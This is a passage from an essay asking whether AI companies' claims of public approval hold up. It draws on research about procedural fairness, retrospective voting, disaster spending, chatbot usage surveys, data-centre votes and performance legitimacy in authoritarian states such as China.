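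Strong moral views can also lead people to put results ahead of procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues cite research by Skitka and others suggesting that people with a firm moral conviction about an outcome care little about how it was reached. A father who believes that AI will cure his daughter's illness may not care where the training data came from, while an author who regards copying work to train AI as theft may not be swayed by the cure. Averaging their views would misrepresent both people.

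I'm not sure where taking training data without permission falls on this range. A program lost about 8 points for using browsing data and about 40 for using race, though the figures come from different studies. My guess is that most people would judge pirating millions of books more harshly than using browsing records, and less harshly than racial discrimination. Scraping public web pages may bother them much less than piracy. If so, evidence that people forgive one kind of copying would not show that they forgive the other.

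### From a ten-minute survey to an industry

Nearly all of these experiments asked people about single decisions, shortly after they had read about them. AI companies make many decisions, and people form opinions of the companies over years. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build lasting trust in an authority even if they do little to make people accept a particular decision. Pan and colleagues give the example of the US Supreme Court, which settled the disputed presidential election of 2000. People complied quickly, and the court's standing did not measurably suffer. Political scientists attribute this resilience to goodwill that people feel towards an institution even when they dislike its decisions.

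A short survey can't show how that goodwill builds up or runs out, so it could underestimate the damage a bad procedure does. A company may get away with one act of copying because people like its product, but people may stop believing its promises when the product fails or the next scandal breaks. A survey could also overestimate the damage, because people may be indignant when a researcher tells them about a wrong but forget it within a month and keep using the product.

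Another weakness is that the stakes are imagined. A participant who reads that an insurer has refused a claim doesn't have to pay the hospital bill. Studies of real disputes reduce this problem, but their results don't clearly favour procedure. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, asked whether politicians could win acceptance for unwelcome decisions by being responsive while making them. They ran a survey experiment and also studied reactions to a plan to reorganise local schools. In the schools case, the importance people attached to getting their way limited what a responsive process could achieve.

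More importantly, none of these experiments varied whether a company had permission to use its training data, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so either. The studies of algorithms appeared between 2020 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and their participants judged programs that made decisions about people, such as who gets a job. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as a tool for writing letters may judge its maker quite differently.

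Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly easily. They could tell some participants that a company had paid for every book it used in training, tell others that it had copied the books from pirate websites, and tell a third group nothing about the books. They could also vary how useful the system was. If participants rated a company with a very useful system and pirated books as highly as one with a mediocre system and paid-for books, usefulness would be making up for the piracy in their eyes. If usefulness hardly changed their view once they knew about the piracy, the result would be closer to Martin and Waldman's findings on race.

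The study should recruit authors as well as users, and ask the same people again some months later. The participants who heard nothing about the books would matter too, because they are probably the most like ordinary users. If they approved of the company and those who knew about the piracy did not, ordinary users' approval would depend on not knowing about it.

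## Judge what performance, use and votes say about approval

Defenders of AI usually cite what people do rather than what they tell researchers. They argue that more than a billion people use chatbots by choice, so those people must approve. Governments make a similar claim when voters re-elect them. Political scientists have examined that claim for sixty years, and a regulator can use their work to judge how much approval to infer from behaviour.

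### How retrospective voting is meant to work

Most voters know little about policy. In *The Responsible Electorate* (1966), the American political scientist V. O. Key argued that they can hold a government to account anyway, by voting to keep it or throw it out based on how things went under it. Morris Fiorina developed the idea in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981). On his account, a voter who doesn't understand the government's economic policy can still ask whether life has got better or worse, and keep a rough running tally of how each party has performed.

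The prospect of a later vote should affect politicians from the day they take office. A mayor who expects residents to judge her on the buses has a reason to run them well. Even badly informed people can therefore make those in power serve them, if they reward and punish the right things.

That takes four steps, according to a 2013 review by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra that Moffett cites in *Identification of an Upper Bound for Retrospective Voting*. Voters observe results, evaluate them, decide who is responsible and act on that judgment. A resident whose bus is always late has to notice the delays, decide whether they are worse than she could reasonably expect, and work out whether the mayor or the bus company is to blame. To act on her judgment, she then needs another candidate who might do better. If many residents go wrong at any of these steps, the mayor's re-election is weak evidence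 that she runs the buses well.

### Floods, lotteries and hurricanes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, had already found a case where voters seemed to make a serious mistake. They compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences.

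Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes. When the government raised it in a county from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and each extra vote took roughly $27,000 of relief. They detected no votes won by preparedness spending, although it was much better value. They estimated that $1 of it prevented more than $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over the life of the projects, allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. The $15 is an average, so the next flood wall might be worth less. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

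Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which counts against the idea that presidents get no credit because the benefits arrive after they leave office. Larger projects did no better than small ones. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for something shared, such as clearing debris. Voters may also reward relief over prevention because they can see the money in a relief cheque but not the flood damage that a wall prevented.

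Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz looked for the same kinds of mistake in games simpler than elections. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (2012), they gave participants an "incumbent" who paid them varying amounts over many rounds, then let them keep the incumbent or take a replacement. The researchers told participants that every round counted equally, and participants earned more by choosing well. Participants still gave too much weight to recent rounds if they learned late that they would have to choose, or if they had read a message drawing attention to recent performance. In another experiment, winning or losing an unrelated lottery affected whether people kept the incumbent.

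Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that voters can be rational when they punish politicians for hurricanes and other events beyond their control, because a hurricane can reveal how well a politician prepared for it. They are responding to the common claim that such voters must be irrational.

Suppose 60 of every 100 mayors are competent, and a challenger has a 50% chance of being competent. In a year without a hurricane, voters learn nothing about the storm drains and sensibly re-elect all 100 mayors. In a hurricane year, they see whose drains work, re-elect the 60 competent mayors and replace the other 40. A researcher would find that hurricanes cause mayors to lose elections, even though no voter blamed a mayor for the weather.

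The older view, that rational voters should ignore such shocks, comes from models in which

result = politician's quality − severity of the disaster + luck

Here a storm does the same damage whoever is in charge, so voters can allow for that damage and judge the politician exactly as they would in a quiet year. But if a storm hurts badly run towns more than well-run ones, its severity changes how much voters can learn about the politician, and so may change how they vote.

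This is a good defence of people who react to disasters, but it doesn't apply to those the lottery influenced, because voters can't learn anything about the incumbent from a lottery. It also explains only partly why preparedness wins no votes. Ashworth and colleagues mention a separate model in which rational voters reward relief but not prevention, so voting this way doesn't prove that voters are foolish.

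Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) make a more direct challenge in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They thought too many researchers had inferred what voters want from how they vote, so they asked people directly. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and only 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. Support fell only modestly after people read arguments for relief. Voters also passed ballot measures on disaster prevention as often as other ballot measures.

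Officials may have misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which legislators were more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness, although voters wanted more of both. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials who expect voters to punish spending on prevention are simply wrong.

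Both sets of findings can be right. Gilens and colleagues explained prevention to people before asking about it, but voters get no such explanation on election day. People may value flood walls and still not reward the politician who built one, because they never heard about it. If so, the problem is mostly that voters don't see the results, and votes can be a poor guide to what people want even when what they want is sensible.

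Moffett chose to study elections for presidents of local trade union branches because all four steps should be easy there. A union president has a fairly narrow job, protecting members' pay and conditions, and party loyalty matters less than in ordinary politics. Moffett compared unions in industries that the Covid recession hit hard with unions in industries it hit much less. In the badly hit industries, the odds that a president stayed in office fell by about 16 per cent, which Moffett thinks is surprisingly little given how bad conditions were. However, members may have judged attribution sensibly, since no union president had caused the pandemic.

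### From voters to users

A defender who infers approval from use needs users to manage the same four steps, and each is harder with AI.

A man who gets a clear explanation of his tenancy agreement from a chatbot can see the benefit immediately, but he can't see whether the company pirated the books it trained on. He also can't see harms that haven't happened yet, or harms the company prevented, for instance by holding back a model that could have helped someone make a pathogen. The chatbot's help is like the relief cheque and safety tests are like the flood wall, so users will probably give a careful company little credit for its tests, and a careless one will probably lose few customers until something goes wrong. People may then reasonably change their minds about the company even if the harm is small, because they have learned how the company works.

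People also need a standard for judging what they observe. In an interview with the Russell Sage Foundation, Malhotra called choosing one "a tricky question" for voters, who might look at their own lives or everyone's, at one year or four, or at how the losing candidate would have done. A chatbot user will probably compare her chatbot with having none, or with last year's version. To judge whether the company should have asked permission, she would need to compare it with a chatbot trained on permitted text, which she has never used. She may also give too much weight to recent performance, because companies release new models every few months and advertise each one.

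It is hard to tell what people should blame on AI or credit to it. If a firm dismisses its translators, AI may be the reason, or the firm may be blaming AI because that sounds more respectable than falling sales. A family that leaves the coast in time because of a better hurricane forecast will probably thank the weather service, without knowing that Google DeepMind contributed to the forecast.

Users differ most from voters in how they can act on their verdict. An election has a date, at least one other candidate, and a loser who leaves office. Moffett cites research by Sanders and Carey on why voters need an alternative before they can meaningfully reward or punish anyone. A user can cancel her subscription, but she will probably move to a competitor that trained its model in much the same way. The first company loses one customer and keeps developing AI. Leaving does almost nothing to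 protect her if she fears that the company's next model will be dangerous, and a novelist who has never used a chatbot has no subscription to cancel.

Some people also use AI without having decided to. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 60 per cent of American adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and another 10 per cent were not sure whether they did. It would be odd to count people as approving of a tool when they don't know whether they use it.

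### A billion users and a worried public

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, about one in seven people alive. When it announced that it had passed one billion, it explained the growth by saying, "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply" (quoted by CTV News).

We can check this against American opinion surveys, because the Pew Research Center has asked the same question about AI since 2021. McClain and Park (2026) report the yearly answers in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and Gottfried and colleagues, also at Pew, report the share of adults who use ChatGPT.

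| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Use of ChatGPT more than doubled in three years, but concern about AI did not fall. The last rise in use is only approximate because Pew changed its question about ChatGPT in 2026. If people were using AI more because they had come to approve of it, at least some of them would probably have become less worried. The confidence OpenAI describes may be only confidence that the product works. About six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Nearly two-thirds thought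 AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 per cent thought it was advancing too slowly.

People outside the United States share this worry. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports a mix of concern and excitement across 37 countries, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

Some people use AI even though it worries them. Among American adults as a whole, the users and the worriers could be mostly different people, since about half don't use chatbots. But the two groups must overlap among Americans under 30, because most of them use chatbots and McClain and Park found that 55 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 39 per cent two years earlier. Young adults were also more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society. Heavy use has therefore not reconciled the young to AI, though they might be even more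 worried if they used it less.

Another explanation is that people are answering different questions. Thirty per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, which is about three in five of those who use them, and only 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked about the next twenty years, 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society and 16 per cent expected it to be good. An accountant can be glad that a chatbot helps with her spreadsheets and still fear that her firm won't need her in five years. In McClain and Park's survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs.

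People may use a product because others do, while wishing that nobody did, which is the most troubling possibility for a defender. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found this with social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using real money in experiments with more than 1,000 American university students. They first measured how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while fellow students stayed on it, and then how the student valued having everyone deactivate it together.

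| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount a user would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Average amount a non-user would pay for the others to leave | $67 | $39 |
| Share of active users who would be better off if the platform did not exist | 64% | 48% |

The answers to the first question alone suggest that TikTok was worth $59 a month to the average student. But the same students would have paid to leave it if their friends left too. These answers are consistent because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes and party invitations, while there is much less to miss if everyone leaves.

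Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a survey to estimate what chatbots are worth to American users. Each person considered giving up chatbots while everyone else kept them, so the answers can't show whether people are glad that chatbots exist.

Chatbots might be a trap of the same kind for some uses. A student may use one for her essays because she thinks her classmates do, and a job applicant may send out a hundred polished letters because everyone else's are polished. Both might prefer that nobody had the tool. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, or uses it to translate a letter from her grandmother, gets a benefit that doesn't depend on what others do. Chatbots are probably less of a trap than TikTok, although that is a guess until somebody runs the experiment with AI.

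Wide use is therefore good evidence that many people find the product worth its price, given that others already have it. A defender can fairly cite it against a critic who says chatbots are useless. But it is poor evidence that users approve of how a company made the product or of what it plans to build next, and it is no evidence about the six in seven people who don't use OpenAI's products each week. Whether using a product could still bind a person who disapproves is a question about consent.

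### Votes on data centres

People have had few chances to vote on AI. The nearest equivalent is a local decision about a data centre. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for Project Blue, a large data centre, after residents objected to how much water and power it would need. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that would use far less water.

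Tucson's residents managed all four steps better than most chatbot users could. They could estimate the costs, they knew whose project it was, and their council could reject it. The council's refusal seems to have had some effect on the design, but it did not stop the project, because the city had authority only over its own land and services.

Such votes are also more about buildings than about AI. A town might refuse a warehouse of the same size because of noise and traffic, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day can vote against a data centre without contradicting herself. Residents who vote yes may likewise want the tax revenue or a payment from the company, and have no opinion on whether the models should have been trained on novels. A defender who dismisses refusals as complaints about noise therefore can't count approvals as support for AI.

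Voters can also punish the officials who deal with the consequences. In November 2025 Georgia's voters removed two Republican members of the state commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign in which rising bills and data centres were prominent. The result does not show whether voters were objecting to AI, because Georgians were also paying for Plant Vogtle, a nuclear power station that had cost billions of dollars more than planned. A voter with a high bill could have cast the same vote whether they blamed the data centres, the power station, the commission or the party in the White House.

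### The 2026 midterms

National elections have this problem on a much larger scale. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and lead to hearings and subpoenas.

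It is less clear that AI decided who won. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. It also includes evidence for the view that AI mattered more, because industry-funded campaign groups did poorly and those that favoured stronger safety rules did well.

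The campaign groups' record isn't conclusive, because a group can choose to back likely winners and look influential whatever voters think about AI. The national result is even harder to interpret, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Transformer's view seems safer, because someone angry about prices or President Trump could have voted for a Democrat without thinking about AI.

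If AI rarely decides how people vote, votes are weak evidence for defenders as well as critics. People's failure to vote against politicians who let the companies build before the election would not show that they approved of AI. Votes are even weaker evidence where both candidates in a race criticise data centres, because a voter who likes AI has nobody to choose and any winner will look like a victory for critics.

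Elections may still change what companies do. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would need Trump's signature. If Congress passes such a law, that would be a real collective decision about AI and much better evidence of authorisation than the midterms. Even then, Americans would have decided only for themselves, because people elsewhere who bear the same risks can't vote in US elections.

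### How the industry explains the hostility

Few people in the industry now claim the public is content. Nadella warned in January about losing social permission, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since spoken of a "crisis of trust". That phrase fits the survey results fairly well. People can rely on a product every day and distrust the company behind it, as many do with their bank. If the problem is trust, better products won't solve it, because this kind of distrust is about how companies behave and who can check on them.

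In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing of the most advanced systems and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were meant to control. Government oversight may not reassure Americans, since two-thirds told Gottfried and colleagues that they had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

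Others blame the people who warn about AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained early in 2026 that respected figures had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. If he is right, the industry is partly responsible for the hostility, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

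The timing gives this view some support. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023, when those warnings became famous. But ChatGPT came out in the same period, and many people may have started to worry after seeing what it could do. More Americans were already worried than excited in 2021, and job loss was already one of their main reasons. As concern among the young rose recently, so did the share who expect AI to reduce jobs, from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. Fear of unemployment seems a more likely cause of the concern than fear of extinction, though executives have warned about jobs too.

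Even if warnings did cause the hostility, that wouldn't make it mistaken. Many people dislike cigarettes because doctors told them about lung cancer, and that is no reason to discount their opinion. The weight an opinion deserves depends on whether the warning behind it is accurate. A regulator could fairly give less weight to hostility based on a false story about AI, but would then also have to give less weight to approval from people who had never heard about the pirated books.

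## Compare with governments that rest on results

Where there are no free elections, people can't vote out a government whose results they dislike, so their rulers need another way to justify holding power. Many say that life has improved under them. This is the closest political parallel to the defence of AI, because AI companies also point to what they have delivered when someone objects that the public never agreed to AI's development.

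### From the Mandate of Heaven to economic growth

China is the usual example of a government that rests on results. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, in *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), argues that a state can justify its power by the values it upholds, by an accepted process such as regular competitive elections, or by its capacity to provide public goods. He calls the last of these performance legitimacy. Most scholars start from Max Weber's list of the sources of legitimacy, which included tradition, charisma and law but not results. Hearn (2018), in *The Idea of Competition in Dingxin Zhao’s The Confucian-Legalist State*, explains that the legitimacy Zhao added comes from the benefits people can see they gain by submitting to a power.

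In China, the idea dates to the eleventh century BC, when the Zhou dynasty overthrew the Shang and had to explain why anyone should obey a successful rebel. *The Mandate of Heaven* (Roy 2022) recounts the Zhou's answer that there could be only one valid ruler, the one approved by a divine force called Heaven. The Zhou said the Shang had lost that approval by ruling badly. The political scientist Elizabeth Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, describes the doctrine as basing a ruler's legitimacy on concern for people's welfare.

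The doctrine was useful to the Zhou, but anyone could later turn it against them. A famine or a flood might mean that Heaven had changed its mind. The doctrine was also partly circular, since a rebel could cite his own victory as proof that Heaven had wanted him to win.

The Communist Party's modern version relies on growth and public services. Birney's *Beyond Performance Legitimacy* (2017) describes how the economy grew more than fourfold in the decade to 2012, while the government reformed healthcare, abolished school fees and ended a tax on farmers. Zhao (2009) argued that this kind of legitimacy is unstable because it depends on concrete promises, and people notice when rulers break them.

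### Huntington's dilemma

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington thought that rulers who depend on results could lose their position by succeeding as well as by failing. In *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991), he asked why at least 30 countries had become democracies since 1974, and two of the five main causes he named concerned results. One was that much of the world had come to accept democratic values, so dictators depended heavily on performing well, and many performed badly. Argentina's generals, for example, gave up power after an economic crisis and defeat in the Falklands War. The other was the worldwide boom of the 1960s, which spread education and enlarged the urban middle class. This weakened dictatorships because such people are harder to govern without asking them.

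Spain's dictatorship ended despite good economic results. In Francisco Franco's last years, unemployment averaged about 3 per cent and the economy grew by about 7 per cent a year, according to Huntington's *The Third Wave*. Spain adopted a democratic constitution in 1978, three years after Franco's death.

The new democracy then performed much worse. Unemployment rose to 20 per cent and growth fell below 2 per cent. By 1980 and 1981 more Spaniards doubted than believed that democracy could solve the country's problems. In 1982 they voted in the Socialists, and their confidence recovered. Throughout these years at least 69 per cent called democracy the best system for Spain, and by 1983 the figure was 85 per cent. Spaniards could reject a government and still support the system that elected it. A ruler who relies only on results lacks this protection, because people who are dissatisfied with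 his results have little reason left to accept him.

China's ruling party is still in power after four decades of growth, which seems to count against the claim that success undermines authoritarian rule. Andrew Nathan of Columbia University thinks success does threaten such rule, but slowly. His evidence comes from the Asian Barometer, which surveyed 14 Asian countries between 2001 and 2016, according to Democracy Digest's *Dictators' dual dilemma* (2020). Nathan's *The dictator's two dilemmas*, in The Strategist, reports that in all but two of the countries analyzed, people with traditional values thought their government more legitimate, whether it was democratic or not. Growth tends to weaken those values. Birney likewise found that younger Chinese trusted leaders less at every level of government, even after allowing for their education and values.

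### What growth leaves out

Heike Holbig and Bruce Gilley argued in 2010 that growth and nationalism, the two usual explanations, cannot by themselves account for support for the Chinese Communist Party. They gave more weight to ideology and to reforms of the party's institutions. Part of the reason is that people judge results against expectations, so five per cent growth can please or disappoint them depending on what leaders have taught them to hope for.

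Party leaders don't rely on results alone either. Perry describes a 2015 meeting with foreign dignitaries at which Wang Qishan, then in charge of fighting corruption, defended the party's right to rule without mentioning growth. He said the party's legitimacy came from history and "the will and choice of the people".

Other authoritarian governments also justify their rule in more than one way. In *Identity, procedures and performance*, von Soest and Grauvogel used experts' assessments of 98 states between 1991 and 2010 to study how such governments justify themselves. They found claims based on identity, procedures and performance. In *A Loyal Base*, Neundorf, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) found that many people in Turkey supported authoritarian rule out of patriotism, attachment to the leader or a belief in strongmen. These attitudes and satisfaction with the government's performance both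 helped to keep voters loyal in a crisis. So when a government like this survives a recession, its past results may not be the reason.

Perry goes further and doubts that support won by good results counts as legitimacy, even if legitimacy depends only on what people believe. Someone can approve of a government's programmes without thinking that it has a right to rule. Weber wanted to explain why people go on accepting some governments when things go badly, and gratitude for growth can't explain that. By her standard, a chatbot user's satisfaction with the product doesn't show what the user believes about the company's rights.

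### How much of the support is real

Surveys regularly find that around 90 per cent of Chinese people support or trust their national government. These results are hard to interpret because people who fear the police may not tell a stranger what they think. Political scientists have tried to address this with list experiments, which let people express an opinion without admitting to it.

Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. One group reads three harmless statements, for instance about food, sport and travel. The other reads the same three plus a fourth, "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

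If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 2.3, the 1,000 people in the second group have agreed with 700 more statements in total. People were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 700 must come from the statement about Xi, so about 70 per cent support him. If 94 per cent say they support him when asked directly, roughly 24 per cent are hiding their opinion.

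The method protects most people because an answer of "two" doesn't reveal which two statements they agree with. But a person in the second group who answers "none" has revealed that she doesn't support Xi. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that few people will reject all of.

Two online surveys in June and November 2020 used this method with about 2,000 people each, chosen to match the Chinese census on age, sex, income and province. When asked directly, more than nine in ten said they supported Xi. The list experiments put support for him and for the system of government between 50 and 70 per cent. Of those who said they would not protest, only 8 per cent gave fear as the reason, but the list experiments suggested that fear kept about 40 per cent of people from protesting.

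Other researchers have found less concealment. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018, soon after China removed presidential term limits. They also describe an earlier face-to-face survey by Wenfang Tang, who found hardly any concealment. The table also includes a comparable study of Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia.

| Survey | What people supported or trusted | Asked directly | List experiment |
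|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2012–13 | Central government | 92% | 88% |
| China, 2018 | Central government | 90% | 77% |
| China, 2018 | Local government | 72% | 67% |
| China, 2018 | Removing the presidential term limit | 60% | 37% |
| China, 2020 | Xi Jinping's leadership | about 94% | 65–70% |
| China, 2020 | China's system of government as the best | 85–89% | just over 50% |
| Russia, 2015 | Vladimir Putin | 87% | about 80% |

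The gaps vary partly because the questions differ. Trusting the central government to do what is right is vaguer than supporting a particular leader or letting him stay indefinitely. Tang's harmless statements may also have protected people less, because one was about attending a sports match every week, which an interviewer could check.

The researchers behind the 2020 surveys regard their figures as an upper limit on support, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. But actual support could be higher than the figures, because some people count carelessly when a list is longer. The estimates are also imprecise. For local government and the term limit, Nicholson and Huang could not rule out that the true figure lay on the other side of 50 per cent.

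Even so, most of these studies suggest that a majority supports the national government and a large minority pretends to. Nicholson and Huang point out that people who withheld support on the term limit question, if only indirectly, were probably not giving automatic answers about trust, so much of the trust seems genuine. In the 2020 lists, university graduates were somewhat more supportive than people who had left school early, contrary to the expectation that education turns people against the party.

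### Trust in village leaders

If people in China cared only about results, how officials govern should make little difference to whether people trust them. Birney tested this with a 2012 survey of 2,300 people in 80 places. She asked about their experiences rather than whether they thought their government was fair, because a cheerful person might praise both the procedures and the leaders. The survey asked whether they had been allowed to help nominate candidates in the local election, whether they had seen information on how to make suggestions to the government, and whether they, their family or close friends had encountered corruption in the past three years.

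People trusted their village or neighbourhood leaders more where nominations were more open and where they had seen how to make suggestions. On a scale from 0 to 3, Birney's model predicts trust of about 1.5 where elections are completely closed and somewhat more than 2 where they are most open. Corruption lowered trust in local leaders, and lowered trust in provincial leaders about half as much, although few people would have dealt with provincial officials themselves. Birney found no evidence that growth or income directly raised trust in local leaders.

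Local leaders might allow open elections only where people already trust them. To account for this, Birney used the year in which each province held its fifth round of village elections. Provinces that started earlier had better election offices, which should make today's elections more open without otherwise affecting what people think of today's leaders. The result held up, but it still depends on that assumption, and an early start could have changed a province in other ways.

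Procedures had no measurable effect on trust in the central government, but people who had come across information about health insurance, a national policy, trusted the central government more. Birney attributes this difference from the village level to distance, because people see how the village chief behaves but mostly see the results of what Beijing does.

That may apply to AI companies too. Most users never see how a model is trained, and they may judge the company by its models' answers. People who live beside a data centre, or a novelist who finds her book in a training set, experience part of the development process directly. A company could therefore be popular with most users while the people it dealt with directly distrust it.

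### Results in democracies

Democracies also depend on results to some extent. Francis Fukuyama, Chris Dann and Beatriz Magaloni gathered ten data sources covering 650,000 people and found that satisfaction with democracy closely followed economic performance. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*, a summary from Stanford University's CDDRL research centre, describes how satisfaction in Argentina, Brazil, Greece and Spain fell sharply in economic crises and rose in good times.

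They also explain why elected governments find it hard to deliver results. Courts, upper houses and regional governments can block a project, property rights make it hard to clear land for a railway, and a minister may get no credit for a bridge that opens after she has left office. An autocrat can move the residents and arrest journalists who ask where the money went. The three still think that delivering results doesn't make an autocracy just, though someone impatient with copyright or planning law might see these obstacles as a reason to let AI companies move quickly.

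Their evidence is a correlation, and disappointing results don't explain every democracy's troubles. Thomas Carothers and Brendan Hartnett point out that India's economy was growing strongly before its democracy began to weaken.

An experiment during the pandemic gave better evidence of cause and effect. For *Government Performance and Democracy*, Becher, Longuet-Marx and colleagues showed 22,500 people in twelve democracies two short messages in July 2020, one about their country's health situation and one about its economy. In Britain, a gloomy message said that Covid had killed 20,000 more people than flu does in a normal year, and that many observers blamed the government for being slow with tests and masks. A more cheerful one said that the Spanish flu had killed four times as many. None of the messages mentioned democracy.

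People who read the gloomier messages became slightly less satisfied with the head of government. Becher and colleagues estimate that each one-point drop in satisfaction with the leader lowered satisfaction with how democracy worked by about half a point. But they found no increase in support for rule by the army, by experts or by a strong leader who ignores parliament. The messages changed opinion only a little, and a real collapse might change it more. Still, the finding is similar to what happened in Spain in the early 1980s, when people blamed the government but kept the democratic system.

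A company that never asked anyone has no accepted procedure to fall back on in a bad year.

### Judging a system nobody has tried

To credit a government with good results, people need some idea of how they would have fared under a different one, and they usually have to guess. *Where the Grass Seems Greener* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such guesses, conducted with 11,377 people during Argentina's 2023 presidential election. Argentina had been a democracy for forty years, with poor economic results, and many voters could only imagine living under another system.

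In the first experiment, people saw a chart of an invented country's economy under a conventional democratic president. One group judged how the economy would have done under a right-wing populist, and nearly half expected it to do better. Another group judged how it would have done under the military, and about 22 per cent expected it to do better. Part of each group then learned that, according to academic research, the economy would have been a tenth smaller after 15 years of populism and a fifth smaller after 25 years of authoritarian rule.

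The second experiment took place just before the run-off and concerned Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile, whose economic record people still dispute. Some participants read that the economic record had been very good and others that it had been very bad. The information came from academic work, newspaper articles or posts on social media.

In both experiments, people who learned of poor results thought less of authoritarian economies and supported authoritarian rule a little less. In the second, unfavourable information also lowered the share who planned to vote for Javier Milei by 1.6 percentage points, assuming that favourable and unfavourable information have equal and opposite effects. Many voters associated Milei with strong leadership and impatience with institutions, and Acemoglu and colleagues stress that they studied this perception, not whether it was accurate. The effect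 on votes in the first experiment was in the same direction, but could have been due to chance.

These changes are small, as one would expect from a few sentences on a screen, but they suggest that some support for governments that rest on results comes from mistaken beliefs about those results. Correcting these beliefs isn't easy. Academic work and newspapers changed people's minds, but social media hardly did, and people who had just read something that contradicted their beliefs were less willing to receive more information.

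AI users face the same difficulty as the Argentines. They can only guess how a chatbot would have turned out if the company had asked first, so they may give it far more credit than the attributable benefit warrants.

### Services in exchange for surveillance

*Algorithmic Governance, Institutional Gaps, and Political Control in Central Asia* reports a March 2025 survey in which Michael Rochlitz and a colleague asked 3,124 people in Kazakhstan about government systems such as facial recognition, automated decisions and digital monitoring. These systems can speed up services and reduce bribery, but they can also help the state find its critics.

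Each participant read one of six versions of the survey. Five presented the systems as an answer to one problem (corruption, radicalisation, security, lack of trust or epidemics), and the sixth mentioned no problem. Half the participants also read that the state could use the systems against protesters or journalists.

Support was 78 per cent even among people who read about neither a problem nor repression. The warning about repression lowered support by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with 24 points in a similar study the researchers ran in Russia in 2022. So some people objected, but most were willing to accept the risk.

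Some respondents even preferred the systems with repression. In Almaty and Astana, the two largest cities, support rose by about half a point on a four-point scale when the survey presented the systems as a tool against corruption and also mentioned repression. Nearly 90 per cent of Kazakhs surveyed considered corruption a major problem. Perhaps city residents imagined the state using its new powers on corrupt officials, although the survey had mentioned protesters and journalists.

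People may have hidden their doubts here too. The warning could have encouraged them to, because objecting to repression in a survey is riskier than objecting to facial recognition. But taken at face value, the results show a weakness in any defence that relies on majority approval, because the people who approved were mostly not the ones who would suffer. When the state tracks a journalist by camera, she loses something that 78 per cent of her fellow citizens have no right to give away, even if they now pay much less in bribes.

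### How far the comparison reaches AI companies

AI companies resemble these governments most where they have power over people who can't vote them out. Nobody elected the engineers who set the rules of a system that rejects job applicants, or the executives who decide how much risk to take with the next model. The comparison barely applies to an app that drafts letters.

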